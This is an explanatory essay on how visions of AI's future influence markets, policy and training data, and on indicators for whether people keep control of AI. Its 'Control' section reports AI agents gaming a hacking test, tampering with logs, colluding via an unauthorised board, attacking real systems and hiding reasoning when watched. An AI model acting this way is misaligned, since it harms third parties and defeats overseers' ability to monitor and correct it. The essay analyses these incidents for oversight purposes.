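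The losses had other possible causes. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) reports that IBM's shares fell after Anthropic announced that its coding tool could modernise COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still run on IBM machines. Anthropic had also just released a security tool, which Wallstreetcn (2026) links to a second day of losses for cybersecurity firms. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) notes that investors were also worried about trade policy.

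| Companies | Fall on Monday | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement; trade policy |
| CrowdStrike, Zscaler | More than 9% | Anthropic's security tool; trade policy |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% | Trade policy |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | At least 4% | Trade policy |

The last two rows, which use figures from The Edge Singapore, are the best evidence that the story mattered. New coding tools don't obviously threaten a food-delivery company, but Citrini had given investors a reason to worry that they might. A proper test would compare each company with similar ones that the memo didn't name. If American Express fell 6% and a lender with the same kind of customers that wasn't in the memo fell 4%, being named would explain only about two of the six percentage points.

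The effect on the overall market was small. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1% on Monday and rose 0.8% on Tuesday, leaving it about 0.2% down. IBM recovered only 3% and was still almost 11% below Friday's price, as one would expect if most of its fall came from real news about its business.

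Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he hadn't expected shares to move. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* quotes him explaining that the memo gave already worried investors a "focus point". *WarGames* did something similar for Reagan, although a government needs months to change a policy, while shareholders can sell in seconds.

Within a few days, the memo had reached some of the country's most senior economic officials, but they disagreed with it and policy did not move in its direction. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said he hadn't read the memo deeply and didn't expect AI to cause a rapid rise in unemployment. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also dismissed it, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a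 rebuttal that blamed the panic on ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

### Experiments on hopeful and alarming messages

Historical cases can't show what would have happened without the vision, but experiments can, at least for small effects on ordinary people.

Julian Fernando and colleagues ran three studies for *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In the first, people who were more inclined to imagine ideal societies also reported more criticism of their own society and more desire to change it. That could be because discontented people imagine ideal societies more often. In the second, participants prompted to think about a utopia expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change society than other participants did. This study measured what people said they intended to do, and many people who intend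 to join a campaign never do.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has found that pleasant fantasies can have the opposite effect. She and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women on a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost about 26 pounds more than those who didn't, but those with the rosiest daydreams about being slim lost about 24 pounds less than those with more negative ones. The study was small and correlational. Later experiments by Heather Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen (2013) are closer to politics. People who imagined a crisis perfectly resolved became less willing to help when helping took a lot of money or effort, but no less willing to meet small requests. One explanation is that the fantasy lets people enjoy some of the success in advance.

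Fernando's third study helps reconcile the two sets of findings. It used Oettingen's technique, in which people imagine the good future and then immediately compare it with the present. This comparison seems to be what makes utopian thinking motivating. A writer who describes cheap medicine in 2041 should therefore also describe the waiting list in 2026 and the obstacles between the two.

Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on climate change, comparing 11 short interventions with a control group among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Alarming information about the damage was the most effective at getting people to share a climate message on social media, raising sharing by 12.1%. Support for climate policies rose most when people wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, but only by 2.6%. None of the interventions made people do more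 of a tedious task that earned real trees for planting, and several made them do less.

Alarm got attention, and thinking about a particular child's future changed opinions slightly, but nothing increased effort. People in rich countries have heard climate warnings for decades, so a first encounter with a story about AI might change their minds more, though the effect might also wear off faster.

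Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms whichever headlines they read. Headlines are much less vivid than a full scenario, though, and the experiments don't show how officials would respond. Officials have limited time and may have to choose between the two problems even if voters don't.

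### How a vision can backfire

A story that warns of an AI race can make a government more likely to join one. Suppose a government rates the possible outcomes out of ten, with 10 for both countries pausing, 8 for racing while its rival pauses, 3 for both racing and 0 for pausing alone. If it thinks the rival has a 30% chance of racing, pausing scores 7 on average and racing scores 6.5, so it pauses. Then officials read a gripping story in which the rival steals a model and races, and they raise their estimate to 50%. Pausing now scores 5 and racing scores 5.5, so the government races.

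The same story could have the opposite effect if officials believed all of it. If they decided that a race between two countries would end as badly as losing a race, the outcome in which both race would also score 0. Pausing would then be the better choice unless the rival was certain to race. The effect depends on which part of the story officials remember. SE Gyges thinks the spy-thriller material about China drowns out the safety argument in *AI 2027*, and Vance's answer to Douthat fits that reading.

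This example is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of failure makes everyone withdraw their money. Likewise, a government that races because it expects its rival to race gives the rival a reason to do so. *AI 2027* denies in a footnote any wish to have this effect and expresses hope that what it describes doesn't happen. The scenario could still encourage a race unintentionally, just as a rumour can ruin a bank even if the person who started it didn't mean to.

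Citrini's scenario could be only partly self-fulfilling. A story about falling prices can lower prices for a while, because investors who expect others to sell will sell first, but it can't make AI agents good enough to replace an accountant.

A forecast of disaster can also turn out wrong because it frightened a government into preventing the disaster, and critics may then call it a false alarm. Forecasters can protect themselves by making conditional predictions, such as a 20% chance of disaster if nobody acts and 5% if the government inspects data centres. If the government does inspect them, the forecast should be judged only by the second number. Forecasters shouldn't be too quick to claim that their warning changed the outcome, though. Nobody has shown that events fell behind the schedule in *AI 2027* because politicians heeded it, and its authors attribute their later dates to slower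 progress and corrections to their model.

### Visions as marketing

Marcus considers stories like *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they make AGI seem imminent and help the companies raise money. Even a frightening story could have this effect. If investors think a company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion, they might value that chance at $1 trillion, and a warning that its product could take over the world may raise their estimate of that chance. Shareholders can lose only their stake, so the disastrous outcomes hardly reduce the price they would pay.

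SE Gyges adds that the plot favours OpenAI. In the slowdown ending, the president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five rival American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which would greatly benefit OpenBrain's shareholders. However, Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of concerns about safety, so he seems unlikely to be promoting it. And even if the story helps the companies, that doesn't affect whether its forecasts are right.

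The problem is more serious when the company is the author. Readers can't observe its motives, but they can check whether its policy proposals match its vision and require it to give anything up. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* applies the first test to Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, but proposed to start with transparency rules and add binding ones once there was more evidence. California took almost three years from the release of ChatGPT to pass a fairly mild transparency law. At that speed, the binding rules would arrive after the AI they were meant to govern. Amodei replies that badly designed rules can become "safety theater" and are hard to repeal. That worry is reasonable, but starting with transparency rules doesn't fit his timetable unless he also has a way to make governments act much faster.

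### The cost of a missed date

A date makes a vision easier to check and to discredit. When the AI Futures Project released a new model in the winter of 2025–26, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2034. Anyone who remembered the date in the title *AI 2027* would have thought the forecast had slipped by seven years.

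Most of that apparent slip came from comparing different things. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that reporters had compared the group's old most likely year with a new model's output, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a result based on Lifland's settings. The forecasts still changed a lot in the nine months from April 2025 to January 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to the start of 2035.

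Kokotajlo's earlier record is less reassuring than either number. His median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It reached 2027 in late 2022, then moved later again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a shift of 40 years in under five years gives ministers good reason not to build a policy around any one date.

Relaxing because a forecast date has moved later would be just as unwise. Marcus told readers to rest more easily and declared that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. An adviser who stopped paying attention in November 2025 would not know that AI has since proved famous conjectures, that the head of Nvidia has announced that AGI is here, or that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has moved its authors' dates slightly earlier again.

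The title of AI 2027 did much of the damage. Lifland says it made people focus on the year more than the authors had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that the group's first priority is being correct, its second is communicating clearly, and its third, "maybe", is reaching particular powerful groups. By that ranking, the title was a mistake even though it attracted attention, because many people took it for a confident prediction. A sentence on the first page such as "Our median is 2028, with a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years" (the 20% is invented for illustration) would have done little harm to the story.

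### Stories in the training data

Visions of AI could influence AI systems as well as their owners. Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about treacherous computers and, more recently, essays explaining how a misaligned AI would deceive its developers. A model might learn from this text that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, tested this by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions more often in test questions. Extra documents about AI behaving well had a larger effect, reducing the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into a helpful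 assistant shrank these differences but didn't eliminate them.

This is good evidence that such text can matter, since the researchers controlled the text each model was trained on. It is less clear how much it matters for the largest models, because they go through far more later training and because answering a question about a hypothetical dilemma is different from acting badly in a real one. The researchers also added large numbers of documents written for the purpose, so the results can't show that one more takeover story on the internet makes a measurable difference.

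Developers and governments need warnings about the danger, so asking people to stop writing them would be a poor response. Companies can instead filter the most harmful documents out of the training data or, as the experiment suggests, add many examples of AI behaving well. Writers can help a little by describing in detail how a trustworthy AI would act when it could cheat, which few stories do.

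### Testing a policy by writing the story

A vision can also help policymakers without persuading anyone. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and expects many proposals to fail this test. Scenario scrutiny reverses GO-Science's stress tests by starting with the policy and looking for a future in which it works.

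Someone writing a detailed scenario keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government or company is acting in its own best interests. For example, some people propose that America should beat China to AGI. If it does so by a year, it could use that time to sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China access, or simply enjoy faster growth until China catches up. The policy is incomplete if its proponents can't say which. A call for "democratic, multinational development" may turn out to have even less content once its author has to specify which countries take part, what votes they get, and where the computers will be.

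The method can lead people to revise a plan as well as reject one. While preparing the scenario that became Plan A, the group wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could code better than any human. They noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. They also gave that work a higher priority in the real world.

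Small policies should be held to a lower standard, because nobody expects a single law to prevent every disaster. The group uses legal liability for AI companies as an example. In *AI 2027*, a company whose Chinese rival is only two months behind won't stop because somebody might sue it. But liability could still prevent other disasters. If an analyst estimates a 10% chance of a catastrophe from criminal misuse and a separate 20% chance of losing control in a race, a law that halves the first and doesn't affect the second reduces the total from 30% to 25%. Such a law may be well worth passing, as long as its supporters don't present it as a solution to the race.

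Writing a detailed story about the future has risks. Readers may argue about trivial details, and the writer may become overconfident after imagining one future so thoroughly. The worst risk is designing a policy for a single story. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes the same danger in defence planning, where a first estimate can shape every later one, especially if planners use only one scenario. One remedy is to write several stories with different starting points, though even a one-page story is better than none.

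Some readers of the proposal object that governments often don't follow their interests, and give Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. Kokotajlo answers that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally, but then its author has to argue that the leader will be irrational in the way the plan requires. Another reader thinks the method misses the question of authority. A story in which "the government pauses training" assumes that somebody has the legal power to order a pause, that the companies obey, and that no court overturns the order. The writer can fix this by naming the official who signs the order and the law that allows it, and by working out what happens when a company refuses.

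## Judging which path society is on

A government can't wait until 2040 to find out whether AI has made life better or worse, so it needs earlier signs, called indicators. A good indicator is something people can observe now that would look different depending on where society is heading.

### The procedure

1. Name the paths and a date, such as "people still control AI in 2035" and "people have lost control by 2035".
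2. Choose indicators that would probably read differently on each path.
3. For every possible reading, estimate how probable it would be on each path. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is on one path than on the other.
4. Publish these estimates before the readings arrive.
5. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of whatever reading turns up.

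Suppose a regulator plans to hide 100 acts of sabotage among an AI company's records and count how many the company's monitors catch. An analyst thinks the monitors have a 60% chance of catching at least 95 if people are going to keep control, and a 20% chance if they aren't. Catching at least 95 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of control. Catching fewer has probabilities of 40% and 80%, a ratio of 2 against. If she starts at even odds, the better result raises her probability of control to 75% and the worse one lowers it to 33%. The test isn't worth running for her if neither result would change her mind.

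A forecaster with several indicators multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose three companies each report that an AI agent broke out of a test, and each report is twice as likely if people are going to lose control of AI as if they aren't. Starting from even odds, 2 × 2 × 2 gives odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%, that people will lose control.

That is correct only if the reports are independent. If all three companies bought the same faulty test from one supplier, the second and third reports add almost nothing, and the odds are about 2 to 1, or 67%. Most real cases fall in between. If the second report multiplies the odds by 1.5 once she knows the first, and the third multiplies them by 1.2 once she knows both, the odds are 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

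People who follow AI already make forecasts about it. In January, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited readers to predict benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. Readers can then check their beliefs about how fast AI is moving against the results. To judge which path society is on, they would also need to say what each result would mean for that question.

### Common errors

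One error is to count gains in AI capability as gains in welfare. If AI designs a promising cancer drug, welfare rises only when patients get the drug, perhaps ten years later, and only if they can afford it.

Another mistake is to choose indicators after seeing the results. Suppose an analyst tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 10% chance of looking alarming by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A pessimist will therefore usually find something to worry about, and an optimist can find good news in the same way.

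People also mistake the amount of news for a trend. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that much of the public debate in 2025 was about whether AI progress was slowing down. That year, the length of tasks the best model could complete, as measured by METR, rose from 41 minutes to almost three hours. Most people never use coding agents, so they didn't see this progress.

It was easy to overestimate how fast break-ins by AI agents were increasing in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed a series of them. Anthropic (2026) announced three on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and then found a fourth, which had happened in January. A graph of announcements would show a sudden jump in July, but part of that jump came from people looking for the first time. An incident count is more useful when divided by the number of tests searched.

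### Control

The largest incident took place at OpenAI in July. Three investigators spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), describes their findings in a summary with the same title. About 1,200 agents were taking a hacking test in separate sealed environments, but they used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then tried for days to get the scoring system to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

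In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the agents were working alone. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, one of them leaked a password, and the model used that password to enter a security company's database.

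Optimists can point out that the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks. Anthropic found no sign of other goals and no attempt to hide evidence. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic's new live monitors also catch this behaviour reliably.

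Pessimists can answer that Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Another of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators at OpenAI calls that attack a major warning shot that could be the last.

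The pessimists have the stronger case, though the evidence is narrower than it seems. The fall from 80% to 30% comes from simulations, and the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that they were in one, so it is unclear how they would behave outside a simulation. On the other hand, one outside partner built all the tests involved in Anthropic's four incidents, so these are not four independent signs. OpenAI's incident is a separate sign, and more worrying because so many agents cooperated. Together, the incidents are stronger evidence of reckless agents causing accidents than of agents secretly planning a takeover.

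### Pace

The best public figures on how far AI has automated AI research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users.

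These rates may exaggerate the improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to give agents easier tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

Spending is a worse indicator because it measures inputs. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and agents worked 11 times as long per researcher as in May. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of an index of AI capabilities. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024, though the two figures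 cover different periods.

METR found a larger change at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that benchmark scores there have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave that number very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had answered quickly in informal polls, and a 12-fold speedup in each person's coding doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast. Using the staff's figure as the indicator would have overestimated the acceleration about sixfold.

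METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away.

Optimists stress that people still supply almost all the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra and most of those behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Faster research could also make AI safer, and the hours OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. But those hours don't measure how safe AI is. OpenAI concedes in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it can't assume safety will keep pace. The same week, its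 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

AI research is clearly speeding up. We can't infer much from this alone about whether the future will be good, since faster progress brings both cures and dangers sooner. It becomes a bad sign if progress on controlling AI doesn't speed up as much, and nobody publishes a comparable measure of that progress.

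### Distribution

Early signs suggest that AI is hurting some workers. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. That year, Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market and found no clear disruption. Both findings can be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

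Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI can't be the main cause, because the share was above 60% until the early 2000s and most of the fall since then happened before chatbots existed. A fall of several points within two or three years, concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would be stronger evidence that what Drago and Laine warn about is starting.

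Ownership of the AI companies matters more as labour's share of income falls. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such sale ever. The richest tenth of American households hold about 87% of the shares that households own, though optimists can say that anybody may now buy a stake in Anthropic and that many people with pensions will own one through index funds. If AI companies paid out an extra $1 trillion a year in proportion to households' current shareholdings, households in the top tenth would receive about $66,000 each on average, and the others about $1,100.

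GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, while models slightly behind them become cheap and common. AI use could therefore spread widely even if the profits stay with a few companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of employees worldwide used AI at work fairly regularly, and over 80% in India, China and Nigeria. But the survey was online and over-represented educated city-dwellers in some poorer countries. Data on whole populations instead show more use in richer countries.

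It is too early to say which way distribution is going. The indicators are good, but so far they have moved too little, or for too many other reasons, to show a direction.

### Governance

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring and outside review. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then.

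Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, offers a hopeful view in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, saying that officials won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done the work. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* gives three reasons for doubt: the accord seems to have no legal force, nobody has given the task force a role in enforcing it, and the president has ruled out federal regulation.

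Hiring an auditor is cheap, so companies would probably do it whether or not they meant to change anything. If an auditor published a serious failing and the company held back a model because of it, that would be much stronger evidence that the company was willing to change.

Outside evaluators have gained real access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says neither company gives the full access it promised. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from METR's earlier report on Anthropic's research, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removals in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development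 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other companies go faster. That is a fair reason to hide them from rivals, but a government inspector could see them without publishing them.

#### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if safety work isn't ready in January. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

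Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland thinks this would do more if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would gain about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, since both use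 the AI Futures Project's model.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would be legally risky. So the delay is probably real, but outsiders can't check its length. The embedded evaluators could settle this by confirming the start date.

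A slowdown can also shrink when researchers switch to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted where its most capable model could run. The computing power for that model's reinforcement-learning experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

Optimists can still see progress, because companies that refused to slow down at all a year ago are now giving something up to do so. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the tools for pacing AI, in a letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These changes make a coordinated slowdown more likely, but the steps taken so far gain days or weeks, and Lifland thinks many years are needed.

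#### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed about 350 experts between April and June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% expected AI rules in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than coherent. The experts were split on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. About 46% expected only a few, 54% expected dozens, and hardly anyone chose an answer in between.

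Only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, were keeping pace with AI. A companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, presents the same result as a forecast, with only 5% expecting institutions to keep up. These claims differ because someone could think that regulators are behind today but will catch up after a scandal.

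The respondents are also an unusual group. CFR recruited them from its members and partner institutes. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America, and of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected advanced AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of the oldest group. The survey shows what well-connected observers expect, which is weaker evidence than what governments do.

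More than 70% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The attack on Hugging Face, a few weeks after the survey closed, partly tested this forecast. It hurt nobody, so it may not count as serious enough, but the American response so far has been a voluntary accord.

### Public trust

In spring 2025, 59% of people in 30 countries said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI. Over the same year, the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%. Optimists and pessimists can each cite one of these figures, but many people evidently see more benefits than drawbacks and are nervous too. The survey is more than 18 months old and predates the incidents of 2026.

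Americans are gloomier. Pew found that even fewer of them were mainly excited about AI in June 2026 than two years earlier. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds think AI is moving too fast, and in a March 2026 survey that Brandt and Segal cite, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. In the Stanford report, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country included. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%.

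A fall in public trust in institutions has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about as likely on a good path as on a bad one. Pessimists see a public that has given up on its institutions, while optimists can reply that worried voters push politicians to act, and both readings are plausible. High trust isn't always a good sign either, since people might trust a system that is quietly taking away their influence.

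A more useful indicator would compare the public's trust in each company with that company's safety record. Public opinion rewards safety if people trust companies with good records more than those with bad ones, but not if trust depends mainly on advertising.

### Composite measures

Some organisations combine many signs into a single figure. The best known is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has shown since 1947 how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 they moved it four seconds closer, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. They consider nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI together, with no formula for converting these into seconds, so the move doesn't show whether AI or a war caused it, or how much the probability of disaster changed. The clock is good at getting attention, but it was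 never meant to be a forecast.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade AI companies on dozens of indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Readers can use the index to see which companies are more careful and whether they improve, but not to judge whether even an A would be safe enough, because the grades mostly cover what companies do and disclose, and nobody knows which practices are sufficient.

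Averages can also hide the most serious problems. Suppose an index averages scores out of ten for human control and material abundance. If control falls from 8 to 2 while abundance rises from 4 to 10, the average stays at 6, but people are in far more danger. Averaging works better for indices of AI capability, because most benchmark scores rise and fall together. Keeping the five groups separate and looking at the worst one is a better way to judge which path society is on.

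### What nobody measures yet

Investigations into AI incidents are too rare and too short. METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded, and which part of training caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take months. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a company has fixed the underlying cause or only the problem that made the news.

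The largest gap in measurement concerns gradual disempowerment, because economic statistics could look good while it happens. Tracking how often people override AI, as Boudreaux suggests, would help, but no country collects such figures for its courts, banks or ministries.

OpenAI has published a breakdown of its coding agents' work into six kinds, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents do more of every kind than in January, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of what they produce. A ministry could sort its own work in the same way. People would be keeping control if AI drafted most letters but they still chose the policies, but they would be losing it if AI also chose which policies ministers saw, even if a minister signed every page.

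Governments could also test whether people are still able to take over from AI. A tax office might run without AI for one day a year and record how many cases its staff could handle. At OpenAI, one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because the researchers now ask agents instead. If this happened everywhere, there might be nobody left who could do the work or notice a mistake.

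The last missing indicator is whether governments still respond to their citizens. Researchers could compare what most voters want with what becomes law, and see whether the link weakens as AI companies supply more of the tax revenue. This would take years of data, so someone needs to start collecting it before the tax base changes.

### Combining the readings

An invented analyst, Priya, began 2026 with even odds on whether people would lose control of AI by 2035. She thinks the year's incidents were twice as likely on the path where people lose control than on the path where they keep it, and the acceleration 1.5 times as likely. But more capable agents contributed to both, so she gives the pair a combined factor of 2 instead of 3. She thinks the new evaluators and delays were 1.25 times as likely on the path where people keep control. Distribution and trust barely bear on her question.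 Her odds become 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6 to 1, which is a 62% chance of losing control. If she had treated all the signs as independent, it would have been 71%.

Somebody who began the year at 10% and accepted the same ratios would end it at 15%. The events of 2026 should therefore make most people somewhat more worried, but they are not strong enough evidence to make Priya and this person agree. Both chose their ratios after the events, so they should trust those ratios less than ones written down beforehand. The last column of this table lists readings to look for from 2027 onwards.

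| Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Verdict so far | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attacking real systems in tests | Several cases, one with about 700 agents | Worse | A year of independent searches that find no serious new case |
| Monitoring | Live monitors work on known cases; a model's reasoning fooled another monitor | Mixed | Monitors catch at least 95 of 100 hidden acts of sabotage that outsiders design |
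| Pace of AI research | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour tasks; Anthropic improves about twice as fast as before | Faster, with safety probably behind | Published measures show control methods improving as fast as capabilities |
| Jobs and labour's share | Some young workers affected; long decline in labour's share | Unclear | Labour's share falls by three points in two years, mostly where firms use AI heavily |
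| Concentration | A few companies lead; cheaper models spread | Unclear | One company gets a year ahead, or public funds acquire large stakes |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Slightly better | An auditor's finding stops a release, or companies miss the deadlines without consequence |
| Outside evaluators | More access, but companies can remove evidence | Better | Evaluators confirm training dates in public, or a company ends their access after criticism |
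| Training delays | Six weeks, worth perhaps two to three days | Barely better | A law or treaty makes all leading developers wait for months |
| Public trust | Americans worried and distrustful; many other countries hopeful | Unclear | Trust starts to follow companies' safety records |
| People's influence over ordinary decisions | No good data | Unknown | Governments publish override rates and the results of days without AI |
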